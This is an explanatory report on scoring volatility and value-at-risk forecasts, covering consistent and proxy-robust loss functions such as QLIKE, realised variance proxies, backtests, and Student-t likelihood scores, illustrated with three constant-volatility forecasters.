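# How to evaluate volatility and value-at-risk forecasts: likelihood scores, risk-management losses and backtests

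## What is forecast, what is observed and what a score must do

Banks, funds and their supervisors try to forecast how much the value of a portfolio of shares, bonds or currencies may change from one day to the next. Volatility describes how widely the portfolio's return may spread around its average. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a loss that the portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance on one day in a hundred. Banks use VaR to set limits for trading desks, and regulators use it to decide how much capital a bank must hold. These forecasts are hard to evaluate because they describe a whole range of possible returns, but only one return is observed each day.

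### Returns, variance and value-at-risk

The return is the percentage change in value over a period, here one day. Before the day begins, the return is random, and its distribution depends on what the forecaster already knows, called the information set. The variance of that distribution is the conditional variance, and its square root is the volatility. Conditioning matters because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, so the long-run average variance can be a poor forecast of tomorrow's variance.

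VaR at level α is the α-quantile of the same distribution, so the return falls below it with probability α. From here on, VaR is expressed as a return, as in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)* (Patton, Ziegel and Chen, 2017), so it is usually negative and a lower number means more risk. A 1% VaR of −2.33% means that the return should fall below −2.33% on one day in a hundred. Much of the literature flips the sign. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, count losses as positive, which makes VaR a high quantile of losses. Their 99% VaR would be the 1% VaR here with the sign reversed.

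An exceedance is a day on which the return falls below the VaR forecast. VaR does not measure how bad such a day is. Two portfolios can share a 1% VaR of −2.33% although one typically loses 3% on its worst days and the other 10%. Expected shortfall (ES) measures this severity as the average return on the days when the return is below VaR. Banking regulation long relied on the 1% VaR and has moved towards ES at the 2.5% level. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, explain that this level was chosen because, for a normal distribution, the 2.5% ES nearly equals the 1% VaR. With a volatility of 1%, the ES is −2.34% and the VaR is −2.33%.

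A variance forecast alone is not yet a VaR forecast. The link is a decomposition of the return:

return = mean + volatility × standardised return

The standardised return has mean zero and variance one. Shifting and stretching a random quantity shifts and stretches its quantiles in the same way, so

VaR = mean + (quantile of the standardised return) × (volatility forecast)

Over a single day the mean is small beside the volatility, and researchers commonly set it to zero. Turning a volatility forecast into a VaR forecast then requires only an assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution the 1% quantile is −2.326, so a volatility forecast of 1% gives a VaR of −2.33%. If the standardised return instead follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, the same volatility gives −2.61%. At the 5% level the order reverses, with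 −1.64% for the normal and −1.56% for the t.

A VaR forecast can therefore be wrong even when the variance forecast behind it is exact. It can also be right by accident. If returns are normal with a volatility of 1%, a forecast that combines a volatility of about 0.89% with that t distribution still gives the correct VaR of −2.33%, because the errors in the volatility and the distribution cancel at this quantile, but not across the rest of the distribution.

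A GARCH model shows how the forecast moves from day to day. GARCH stands for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, and these models build tomorrow's variance from today's variance and today's squared return. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, use this version in their simulations:

next variance = 0.05 + 0.85 × current variance + 0.10 × (current return)²

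If returns are measured in percent and the current variance is 1, a return of −3% raises the next variance to 0.05 + 0.85 + 0.90 = 1.80. Volatility rises from 1% to 1.34%, and the 1% VaR under a normal distribution drops from −2.33% to −3.12%.

Some VaR forecasts don't use a variance forecast. Historical simulation, for example, takes the quantile directly from recent returns. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compare this method with variance-based forecasts for S&P 500 futures. They assume normality to convert two variance forecasts into 1% VaRs, one from a GARCH model and one from the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which uses intraday prices. Their historical simulation forecast is the 1% quantile of the last 250 daily returns.

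### Forecasting out of sample

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. Evaluators therefore judge forecasts out of sample, on days not used to estimate the model. They usually do this with a rolling window. With a window of 250 days, the forecaster estimates the model on days 1 to 250, forecasts day 251, and then records that day's return. The forecaster next re-estimates the model on days 2 to 251 and forecasts day 252, and so on. With 1,250 days of data, this gives 1,000 pairs of forecast and outcome.

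The length of the window is a compromise. A short window adapts quickly to new conditions but contains little information about extremes. One percent of 250 days is two and a half days, so a 1% VaR from historical simulation over such a window depends on the two or three worst returns. The evaluation sample also contains few extremes, since a correct 1% VaR produces about ten exceedances in 1,000 days.

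Once each forecast is paired with an observation, the evaluator no longer needs the model. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, takes forecasts as "primitive" and leaves aside how they were produced, so the same methods apply to an elaborate model and a trader's rule of thumb. However, each forecast must use only information available the day before.

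Each forecast is scored against an outcome. VaR is a quantile of the return, so its forecast can be compared with the observed return. The true quantile is never observed, but a suitable score does not need it, because the average score over many days is lowest for the right quantile. Variance describes the spread of the returns that could have occurred, which a single return cannot show, so the evaluator must use an observable volatility proxy in its place. If the mean return is zero, the squared daily return equals the conditional variance on average, though it may be far off on any given day. Realised variance, the sum of squared returns within the day, is usually closer.

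### What a score must do

A loss function, or score, turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and in this report smaller is better. The evaluator averages this number over all days and prefers the forecast with the lower average. Some sensible measures of distance between forecast and outcome may still be unsuitable as scores.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that under some scores a forecaster who ignores the data can beat one who knows the process that generated it. He simulated 100,000 days of squared returns from a GARCH process whose variance averages 1, and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knows the process and forecasts the true conditional variance each day, the "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist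 and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist has the lowest average relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast.

The simulation is correct, because expected absolute error is minimised by forecasting the median rather than the mean. Suppose an outcome is 0 on three days out of four and 4 on the remaining day, so its mean is 1 and its median is 0. A forecast of 1 has an expected squared error of 3, and a forecast of 0 has 4. Their expected absolute errors are 1.5 and 1, so the forecast of 0 scores better on that measure. Squared returns are skewed in the same way, with many small values and a few very large ones. Under normality their median is only 0.455 times the variance, so a forecaster judged by absolute error scores better by forecasting below the variance.

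The score should therefore match the quantity being forecast. A loss is consistent for a quantity if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the quantity's true value, and strictly consistent if every other forecast has a higher one. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean. Brehmer (2017) proves this in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* by showing that the expected squared error of a forecast x exceeds the minimum by exactly (x − mean)², which is zero only at the mean. Absolute error is consistent for the median, because moving the forecast towards the side with more probability reduces the expected error until half of the probability lies on each side.

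When a forecaster issues an entire distribution, the loss must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is smallest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. The standard example is negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the realized return. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, point out that a consistent loss for a single number also yields a proper rule for distributions, though often one that cannot tell different distributions apart. For example, a loss for the 1% quantile cannot separate the normal distribution with volatility 1% from the t distribution with volatility 0.89%, since both have a 1% quantile of −2.33%.

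A quantity is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent loss. The mean is elicitable, through squared error, and so are quantiles, but variance on its own is not. A return that is certain to be +1% has variance zero, as does one that is certain to be −1%. If variance had a strictly consistent loss, a forecast of zero would therefore have the lowest expected loss in both cases. Suppose instead that a fair coin toss determines which of the two returns occurs. The expected loss of any forecast is then the average of its expected losses in the two cases, so zero would still have the lowest. But the variance is now 1, so no such loss can exist.

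The argument fails if the mean is known to be zero, because that rules out both of the certain returns. Variance is then the mean of the squared return, and means are elicitable, so the zero-mean assumption is what makes it possible to score a variance forecast. Like variance with an unknown mean, ES is not elicitable alone, but Fissler and Ziegel proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that VaR and ES are elicitable together under mild conditions.

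The table lists, for each kind of forecast, what the evaluator compares it to and a suitable loss. QLIKE is a loss for variance forecasts, and the quantile loss is a piecewise linear loss for quantile forecasts.

| Forecast | Compared with | Suitable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Variance (mean return zero) | Squared return or realised variance | Squared error, QLIKE |
| Quantile (VaR) | Return | Quantile loss |
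| VaR together with ES | Return | Joint VaR–ES loss |
| Whole distribution | Return | Negative log-likelihood |

Suppose two forecasters each make the best use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more. Holzmann and Eulert prove that, under a strictly consistent loss, the better informed forecaster never has the higher expected loss. Their expected losses are equal only if the extra knowledge does not change the forecast.

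### Acceptable, or better than the alternative?

A supervisor may ask whether a bank's VaR forecasts are acceptable as they stand. A backtest addresses this question by checking whether one series of forecasts agrees with what happened, usually by examining the exceedances. A risk manager choosing between two models wants to know which forecasts better, so the evaluator computes the average loss of each model's forecasts and tests the difference.

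*Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) shows by example that a VaR forecast can have the correct exceedance rate without using all the available information. Each day's return is normal with variance 1 around a mean that changes randomly from day to day. An informed forecaster knows the day's mean and sets the 1% VaR 2.33 below it. An uninformed forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and forecasts −3.29 every day. In the long run the return falls below either forecast on 1% of days, so counting exceedances gives no reason to reject the uninformed forecaster. In simulations of 250 days each, traditional backtests tended to accept the constant forecast.

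Dimitriadis and Puke find the same tension in real data on S&P 500 futures between 2008 and 2022. The HAR model's VaR forecasts have the lowest average quantile loss, 4.02, which is significantly lower than the 5.11 for historical simulation. But a test of whether the forecasts agree with the outcomes rejects the HAR forecasts (p = 0.003) and does not reject historical simulation (p = 0.32). A bank that had to pass only this test would have reason to keep historical simulation despite its higher loss.

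Passing a backtest means only that the data did not contradict the forecasts. Nolde and Ziegel stress that an evaluator can almost never bound the chance of passing a wrong model, because a model can be wrong in too many ways. Fissler and colleagues observe that when a model fails, the standard method that replaces it might fail the same test and be worse. Comparing the two methods' losses guards against choosing the worse one, but it does not tell a supervisor whether the better one is adequate, since even that one may put VaR far too close to zero.

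### Forecasts A, B and C

The following example illustrates these distinctions, and all the later calculations use it. Daily returns are independent and normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1%. Three forecasters know that the distribution is normal with mean zero, and each forecasts a constant volatility. A's forecast is correct, B's is too low and C's is too high.

| Forecast | Volatility | Variance (percent squared) | 1% VaR |
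|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1.00% | 1.00 | −2.33% |
| B (too low) | 0.80% | 0.64 | −1.86% |
| C (too high) | 1.25% | 1.56 | −2.91% |

A has the lowest expected loss under any strictly consistent loss function. Nolde and Ziegel note that the usual VaR losses give a lower expected loss to the closer of two forecasts on the same side of the truth, so a forecaster who announced a volatility of 0.9% would do better than B. But B and C lie on opposite sides, and consistency does not determine which of them has the lower expected loss. Their errors are equal as ratios, since each volatility is off by a factor of 1.25, but C's VaR is further from the correct one in percentage points (0.58, against 0.47 for B). However, a bank that relied on B would hold too little capital, while one that relied on C would hold too much.

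## Scoring variance forecasts when the true variance cannot be seen

Ranking B and C requires a proxy for the true variance, and the squared daily return is a very noisy one. If returns are normal with a variance of 1, the squared return is below 0.46 on half of all days and above 3.84 on one day in twenty. This noise cancels out over a long sample under some loss functions, but under others it changes which forecast has the lower average loss, however long the sample is.

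Patton calls a loss "robust" if it ranks any two variance forecasts by expected loss in the same order, whether the forecasts are scored against the true conditional variance or an unbiased proxy. A proxy is unbiased if it equals the conditional variance on average, given what the forecaster knew the day before. This report uses the term "proxy-robust" because "robust" elsewhere in statistics usually means insensitive to outliers, and these losses can be very sensitive to them.

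### Nine common losses

Patton worked out which forecast minimizes expected loss under each of nine loss functions from published volatility studies. Eight apply squared or absolute error to the variance, its square root, its logarithm, or the ratio of proxy to forecast. Researchers had often chosen the variants to keep a few extreme days from dominating the comparison. The ninth is QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood.

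In the table, x is the proxy and h is the forecast. The last two columns give the best forecast as a multiple of the true variance when the proxy is the squared return, first for normal returns and then for returns that follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom.

| Loss | Formula | Normal | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − h)² | 1 | 1 |
| QLIKE | log h + x/h | 1 | 1 |
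| Squared error on standard deviations | (√x − √h)² | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Squared error on logarithms | (log x − log h)² | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Proportional squared error | (x/h − 1)² | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Absolute error | abs(x − h) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Absolute error on standard deviations | abs(√x − √h) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Absolute error on logarithms | abs(log x − log h) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Proportional absolute error | abs(x/h − 1) | 2.36 | 2.73 |

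Expected squared error is smallest when the forecast h equals the mean of the proxy, which is the true variance σ². Expected QLIKE is log h + σ²/h, and its slope, 1/h − σ²/h², is zero only at h = σ². In both cases the best forecast depends only on the mean of the proxy, so the shape of the return distribution does not affect it.

Squared error on standard deviations compares √h with the absolute return. The best √h is therefore the average absolute return, which for a normal distribution is σ√(2/π), or 0.80σ, so the best variance forecast h is 0.64σ² instead of σ². This happens because the squared return is an unbiased estimate of the variance, but its square root underestimates the standard deviation on average.

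The gap is wider with logarithms. The best log h is the average of log r², where r is the return. For normal returns this average equals log σ² − 1.27, because days on which the price hardly moves have very negative logarithms and pull it down. The best h is therefore e^(−1.27) = 0.28 times the true variance.

With u = 1/h, the expected proportional squared error is u² × E[r⁴] − 2u × E[r²] + 1, where E denotes an average over the possible returns. This is smallest when u = E[r²]/E[r⁴], so the best forecast under this loss is h = E[r⁴]/E[r²], which for normal returns is 3σ⁴/σ² = 3σ². A forecaster can reduce the loss by raising h above σ², because a larger h shrinks the penalty on days with very large squared returns.

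Absolute error is smallest on average when the forecast is the median of the squared return, 0.45σ². Measuring the error in square roots or logarithms gives the same forecast, because neither changes which day is the middle one. Proportional absolute error is smallest on average at the forecast h for which days with squared returns below h contribute half of the total of all squared returns. A minority of days with large returns makes up most of that total, so this forecast is high, at 2.36σ².

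Under squared error on standard deviations, the three forecasters' expected losses are 0.40 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.57 for C, so B beats A even though A's forecast is correct. Under proportional squared error, the expected losses are 2.00 for A, 5.20 for B and 0.95 for C, so C beats A. Patton suggests these distortions as one explanation for why the best volatility model changes with the loss function in many studies.

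He does not call the other seven losses invalid. If a forecaster's costs follow one of them, the forecast in the table is the right one to issue, although it is not a forecast of the variance.

### The form of a proxy-robust loss

Noise in the proxy raises the expected loss by roughly half the variance of the noise times the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the proxy changes. The curvature of squared error is 2 for every forecast, so replacing the true variance with the squared return adds 2 to all three expected losses, taking them from 0, 0.13 and 0.32 to 2.00, 2.13 and 2.32. The curvature of proportional squared error is 2/h², which is smaller for high forecasts, so noise adds least to the expected loss of C. For squared error on standard deviations, the curvature rises with h, so noise adds least to the expected loss of B.

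Peter Hansen and Asger Lunde had already shown that a loss is proxy-robust if this curvature does not depend on the forecast. Patton found the complete class. Under technical conditions, a loss is proxy-robust if and only if it has the form

L(x, h) = D(h) + B(x) + C(h) × (x − h)

where C is a strictly decreasing function, D is an antiderivative of C (its slope is C), and B is any smooth function of the proxy alone. Setting C(h) = −2h and B(x) = x² gives squared error, and C(h) = 1/h with B(x) = 1 gives QLIKE.

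B(x) is the same for every forecast, so it drops out of any comparison. Everywhere else the proxy appears only to the first power, multiplied by a function of the forecast, so taking the expectation replaces the proxy with the true variance. This form is therefore sufficient for a loss to be proxy-robust, and it is also necessary. The true variance is the best forecast when the outcome is the true variance itself, and a proxy-robust loss must keep it the best forecast under every possible distribution of the noise. Patton shows that the slope of the loss in h must then be (x − h) times a function of h alone, and integrating that slope gives the form above.

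The form also preserves the size of the difference in expected loss between two forecasts, as the squared-error figures show. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) proves, in a closely related framework, that preserving the order and preserving the differences are equivalent, so requiring both is no more restrictive than requiring one.

### Why squared error and QLIKE stand out

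Infinitely many functions C satisfy the condition, and some have an awkward property. Patton constructs a proxy-robust loss under which a forecast of 1/3 beats a forecast of 3/2 when the true variance is 1, but loses to it when all three numbers are doubled. A change of units should not decide a comparison. To rule this out he requires the loss to be homogeneous, so that multiplying the proxy and the forecast by the same factor only multiplies the loss by a power of that factor. The losses that meet both requirements form a family with one parameter, b:

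- L = [x^(b+2) − h^(b+2)] / [(b+1)(b+2)] − h^(b+1) × (x − h) / (b+1), for b other than −1 and −2
- L = h − x + x × log(x/h), for b = −1
- L = x/h − log(x/h) − 1, for b = −2

Setting b = 0 gives half the squared error, and b = −2 gives QLIKE, shifted so that it is zero when the forecast equals the proxy.

Patton proves that squared error is the only proxy-robust loss that depends solely on the difference x − h, and that QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on the ratio x/h. (QLIKE is also, up to constants, the negative log-likelihood of a normal return with mean zero.) Squared error therefore gives turbulent days much more weight relative to calm days than QLIKE does. Suppose a forecast is 20% too low on two days, one with volatility of 1% and the other with volatility of 3%. The variances are 1 and 9, so the squared error is 81 times as large on the second day, while the QLIKE loss is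 the same on both.

### Penalties for forecasts that are too low or too high

The slope of every loss in the family is h^b × (h − x), so b determines how steep the loss is at low forecasts relative to high ones. The table shows the losses from forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 when the outcome is 1.

| b | Forecast 0.5 | Forecast 1.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 0 (half squared error) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.0 |
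| −1 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 2.0 |
| −2 (QLIKE) | 0.307 | 0.072 | 4.3 |
| −5 | 1.417 | 0.034 | 42 |

A bank that minds underestimating risk more than overestimating it can thus choose a lower b and keep the protection against noise.

This choice also determines whether B or C ranks higher. Under squared error, the expected loss exceeds A's by (0.64 − 1)² = 0.130 for B and (1.5625 − 1)² = 0.316 for C. Under QLIKE, the excess is 1/0.64 + log 0.64 − 1 = 0.116 for B and 1/1.5625 + log 1.5625 − 1 = 0.086 for C. B therefore ranks ahead of C under squared error but behind it under QLIKE, although both losses are proxy-robust and rank A first. The ranking switches at b = −1.5, where forecasts that are too low and too high by the same factor have the same loss, so B and C tie.

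*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) objects that QLIKE rankings incorrectly favour forecasts with an upward bias. This fairly describes the choice between B and C. However, expected QLIKE is still lowest at the true variance, so a forecaster who knows the true variance cannot improve their expected score by inflating the forecast.

### When two proxy-robust losses disagree

Patton found a disagreement of this kind in data on IBM shares. He compared two forecasts over 2,500 days from 1994 to 2003. One was the average squared return of the previous 60 days. The other was the RiskMetrics forecast, which adds 0.94 times the previous forecast to 0.06 times the latest squared return. He measured the gap in average loss with the t-statistic of a Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether the gap could be due to chance. Positive values favour RiskMetrics, and values beyond 1.96 in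 either direction are significant at the 5% level.

The statistic under QLIKE was 1.94 with squared returns as the proxy, and between 2.21 and 2.73 with realised variance. Under squared error it was negative for every proxy, between −0.03 and −0.80. The two losses gave opposite signs, but only the QLIKE result was statistically significant, and the squared-error result is compatible with no difference.

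Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that two proxy-robust losses may produce completely contradictory rankings, and they use such conflicts to challenge the practice of allowing only proxy-robust losses. They propose two likelihood-based losses instead, one built on a t distribution for daily data and one on an F distribution for intraday data. These are not exactly proxy-robust, but they are less sensitive to outliers.

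Proxy-robust losses can rank the same forecasts differently, as B and C show. Proxy-robustness means only that each loss gives the ranking it would give if the true variance were visible. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that all consistent losses give the same ranking if every model is correctly specified and free of estimation error, and if the forecasters' information is nested, so that of any two forecasters one knows everything the other knows. Real forecasts rarely meet these conditions, and Patton recommends that whoever commissions the forecasts name one specific loss for the evaluation.

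The proposed alternatives have their own drawback, since a loss based on a t density is minimized at the true variance only if the assumed shape is right. If returns are normal but are scored using a t density with five degrees of freedom, the variance forecast that scores best is about 1.22 times the true variance. Outliers are still a concern, because one crash can decide a squared-error comparison in a finite sample, but QLIKE already reduces that problem considerably.

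Patton and Sheppard examined this by simulating returns from the GARCH process described earlier. They compared two forecasts, one based on the true variance and one based on a GARCH model with too much or too little persistence. They multiplied both by random errors with a standard deviation of about 6%, so that neither was perfect. They counted how often the Diebold-Mariano test detected the better forecast for values of b from −5 to 2. Power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was generally highest at or near b = −2 and dropped markedly for large b. The main exception was the smallest sample, 100 days with squared returns, where power was low for all values of b.

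Under squared error, the difference between two forecasts' losses contains the squared return multiplied by the difference between the forecasts. GARCH-type forecasts are built from past squared returns, so this product behaves like a fourth power of returns, and its variance is finite only if slightly more than eight moments of returns exist. Fat-tailed financial returns often don't have that many finite moments. Under QLIKE, the squared return is instead multiplied by the difference between the inverse forecasts, which stays bounded as long as the forecasts stay away from zero.

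*Proper-Score Observation-Driven Filters* (2026) points out that differences in QLIKE computed from squared returns can also have infinite variance if returns follow a t distribution with four or fewer degrees of freedom. The usual standard errors then no longer apply.

### Better proxies

An evaluator can also choose a less noisy proxy for the true variance. With a true variance of 1 and normal returns, the squared daily return has an error variance of 2. Realised variance built from m equally spaced returns within the day has an error variance of 2/m, if volatility is constant during the day and the price does not jump. The New York trading day contains 13 half-hour intervals or 78 five-minute intervals, so the error variance falls to 0.15 with half-hour returns and 0.026 with five-minute returns. Where intraday prices are unavailable, the evaluator can use the range, the gap between the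 day's highest and lowest log price. The squared range divided by 4 log 2 (about 2.77) is an unbiased proxy under the same assumptions, with an error variance of 0.41.

As the noise shrinks, so do the distortions. These are Patton's figures for the best forecast as a multiple of the true variance:

| Loss | Squared return | Range | Half-hourly | Five-minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, QLIKE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
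| Squared error on standard deviations | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on logarithms | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Proportional squared error | 3.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Absolute error (first three versions) | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Proportional absolute error | 2.36 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

The choice of loss can matter even with five-minute data, although this is not apparent from the last column. Patton and Sheppard tested this with more realistic price models. Two models in which volatility changes during the day gave almost the same figures as before. In a third, with two volatility factors that produce jump-like moves, the best forecast even with five-minute data was 0.35 times the true value under absolute error and 6.70 times under proportional squared error. The best forecasts under squared error and QLIKE were within about 1% of the true value in every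 case.

Better proxies help even when the loss is proxy-robust, because proxy-robustness concerns expected loss and an evaluator has only a sample. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) shows that a large error in the proxy can reverse a ranking even under squared error or QLIKE. Such reversals are very common on single days. With squared returns as the proxy, B has a lower QLIKE than A on about 63% of days, and A has the lower average only because B's losses are so much larger on the other days.

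Separating B from C takes far longer because their expected QLIKE differs by only 0.03. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 7,600 days (roughly 30 years of trading) with squared returns, but after about 100 days with five-minute realised variance. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves that better proxies lower the variance of loss differences, and finds that combining high-frequency data with QLIKE improves comparisons substantially.

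Very frequent prices can bias realised variance because they bounce between the levels at which dealers buy and sell, so the finest data are not always the best choice. Patton and Sheppard note that half-hourly prices are generally considered free of such effects, while five-minute prices are not. Half-hourly data still bring most of the benefit of finer data. In Patton and Sheppard's simulations of a different test, which regresses the proxy on the forecast, 100 days of half-hourly data had about as much power as 1,000 days of squared returns.

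### Traps in practice

QLIKE divides by the forecast, so a forecast near zero can produce an enormous loss. Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026) had this problem in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, which tests whether financial news improves volatility forecasts for eleven US stocks. They fitted linear regressions, which can produce negative forecasts, and raised any annualised volatility below 0.000001 to that floor. One regression forecast of Mastercard's volatility for 30 July 2015 was −0.011, while the outcome was 0.197. With the floor applied, that day's QLIKE was (0.197/0.000001)², or about 39 billion. The average over all 3,553 forecasts in the series was 11 million.

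The paper keeps its original floor and also reports the average under others. The average falls to 11.5 with a floor of 0.001 and to 0.26 with a floor of 0.01, so the reported figure depends almost entirely on an arbitrary constant. The model was poor by other measures too, with a mean squared error almost ten times that of the benchmark regression. An evaluator should fix the floor before seeing the results, count the forecasts it changes and report how the average varies with the floor.

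The order of the steps also matters, because a correction applied after the floor can push a forecast back below it. *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* (2026) applies its floor first and then multiplies some forecasts by a correction factor, but reports that this never pushed a forecast below the floor in its main evaluation.

That correction factor is needed because many models forecast the logarithm of variance, and converting such a forecast back to variance tends to give a number below the mean, for the same reason as the 0.28 in the first table. The study estimates the factor from earlier forecast errors. A similar mismatch can arise when a researcher selects a model by its squared error on logarithms and then reports QLIKE. *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* (2026) warns that the selected model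 may not be the best under QLIKE.

Bias in the proxy is more serious than noise, because no loss protects against it. If the proxy averages 0.75 times the true variance, every proxy-robust loss has its minimum at 0.75 times the true variance. A common cause of bias is that realised variance from trading hours leaves out price changes between the close and the next morning's opening. Suppose a quarter of the daily variance arises overnight and the forecasts are for the full day. Expected QLIKE is then 0.750 for A and 0.726 for B, so B scores better even though it understates risk. Adding the squared overnight return to realised variance removes this bias but adds some noise.

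Lis and colleagues used a measure that includes overnight moves, the Yang–Zhang estimator, which combines them with the day's opening, high, low and closing prices. But they computed it over the past 252 days, so successive values share all but one of their days. The best forecast on average was the last available value. They acknowledge that the usual theory does not show that such a smoothed series is an unbiased proxy for the next day's variance.

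Two versions of QLIKE are in use. *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH* (2026) reports log h + x/h, while *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* reports x/h − log(x/h) − 1. They differ by log x + 1, which does not depend on the forecast, so they give the same rankings and loss differences but different averages and percentage improvements. With squared returns in percent, B's expected loss is 12% above A's in the first version (1.116 against 1.000) and 9% above it in the second (1.387 against 1.270). With returns in decimals, the first version gives −8.09 for B and −8.21 for A, and a percentage comparison makes no sense. The second version is unaffected by units, but it is undefined when the proxy is zero, which happens with squared returns on any day the price does not change.

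## Negative log-likelihood, over all returns and in the loss tail

QLIKE depends on a forecast only through its variance. A forecaster who also states the shape of the return distribution, as every VaR forecast built on volatility requires, can be scored on the whole distribution. The standard score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) introduced earlier. With f for the forecast density and r for the return that occurred, it is

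NLL = −log f(r)

This formula uses only the forecast density at the realised return, a property called locality. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) cites proofs that NLL is, up to a scale factor and a constant, the only smooth, proper and local score for continuous outcomes. The paper considers locality an advantage, because it seems odd to reward a forecast for the probabilities it gave to returns that did not occur. However, locality also means that NLL gives no credit for putting probability close to the realised return. If the return is −3%, two forecasts with the same density at −3% have the same loss, even if one put most of its probability near −3% and the other put most of it far away.

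### Half of QLIKE plus a constant

For a normal density with mean zero and variance h,

NLL = ½ log(2π) + ½ (log h + r²/h)

The second bracket is QLIKE with the squared return as proxy, and ½ log(2π) adds the same 0.919 to every forecast's loss. Gaussian NLL therefore ranks variance forecasts exactly as QLIKE does, with differences half as large. The expected Gaussian NLL is 1.419 for forecaster A, 1.477 for B and 1.462 for C.

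Like QLIKE, Gaussian NLL belongs to Patton's proxy-robust class, so it remains a valid score for variance forecasts when returns are not normal. The assumption that returns have zero mean matters more than normality. Livieri and Palmari note in *Proper-Score Observation-Driven Filters* that if the forecaster subtracts an estimated mean, the squared return equals, on average, the variance plus the squared error in that mean. The extra term is usually tiny for daily returns. For example, an error of 0.05 percentage points adds 0.0025 to a variance of 1.

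A difference in NLL can be read as a ratio of densities. B's expected loss exceeds A's by 0.058, so B's density at the realised return is typically e^(−0.058), or 0.94, times A's. The level of NLL can't be interpreted this way because it changes with the units of the returns, as the first version of QLIKE does.

### Student-t densities

Daily returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, and forecasters often replace it with a Student's t distribution. With ν degrees of freedom (more than two) and variance h, the loss is

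NLL = constant + ½ log h + ½ (ν + 1) × log(1 + r² / ((ν − 2) h))

The constant depends on ν and is 0.758 for ν = 6. The factor ν − 2 makes h the variance. Textbook t densities use ν instead, so h is only a scale parameter. For ν = 6 the variance is then 1.5h, and confusing the two versions misstates every variance by a factor of 1.5.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on the shape of the forecast density as well as its scale, so it can rank models differently from QLIKE. Livieri and Palmari compared models on twelve stock indices with daily data from 2000 to 2024 (from 2007 for one index). They estimated each model on the first 70% of an index's history and kept the parameters fixed for the remaining 30%. They fitted two of the models by minimizing NLL, one with a normal density and the other with a t density with six degrees of freedom. The normal model had the lower average QLIKE, 1.007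 against 1.016, but the t model had the lower NLL, 1.394 against 1.422.

The identity with QLIKE shows that the t model's advantage came from the shape of its density, not from its variance forecasts. Under a normal density, those forecasts would have had an NLL of ½ × 1.016 + 0.919 = 1.427, which is 0.005 worse than the normal model. Using the t density instead lowered the NLL by 0.033. QLIKE is therefore the better score for comparing variance forecasts, and NLL for comparing forecasts of the whole distribution. Livieri and Palmari give no standard errors, so either gap could be due to chance.

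Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero shows why a t-based NLL with the wrong shape is not smallest at the true variance. For six degrees of freedom, the best constant h satisfies

h = average of [ 7 / (4 + r²/h) ] × r²

This is a weighted average of squared returns. The weight is 1.75 for a return near zero, 1 when r² is three times h, and close to zero for extreme returns. A return eight times the volatility has a weight of 0.10, so it contributes 6.6h to the average instead of 64h, and no return can contribute more than 7h. If returns follow this t distribution, the higher weights on ordinary days and the lower weights on extreme days cancel, and the best h equals the true variance. If returns are normal, extreme days are too rare to cancel the higher weights, so the best h is above the true variance. If the tails are fatter than assumed, the best h is below the true variance.

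The table gives the size of this effect, as calculated by Livieri and Palmari. It also gives each score's efficiency, meaning its precision in estimating a constant variance relative to the best possible estimator, after correcting for any shift in the target. An efficiency of 0.60 means the estimator needs 1/0.60, or 1.67, times as many days as the best one for the same precision.

| True distribution (variance 1) | Best variance under t₆ NLL | Efficiency, Gaussian NLL | Efficiency, t₆ NLL |
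|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| t, 6 degrees of freedom | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.87 | 0 | 0.98 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.68 | 0 | 0.94 |

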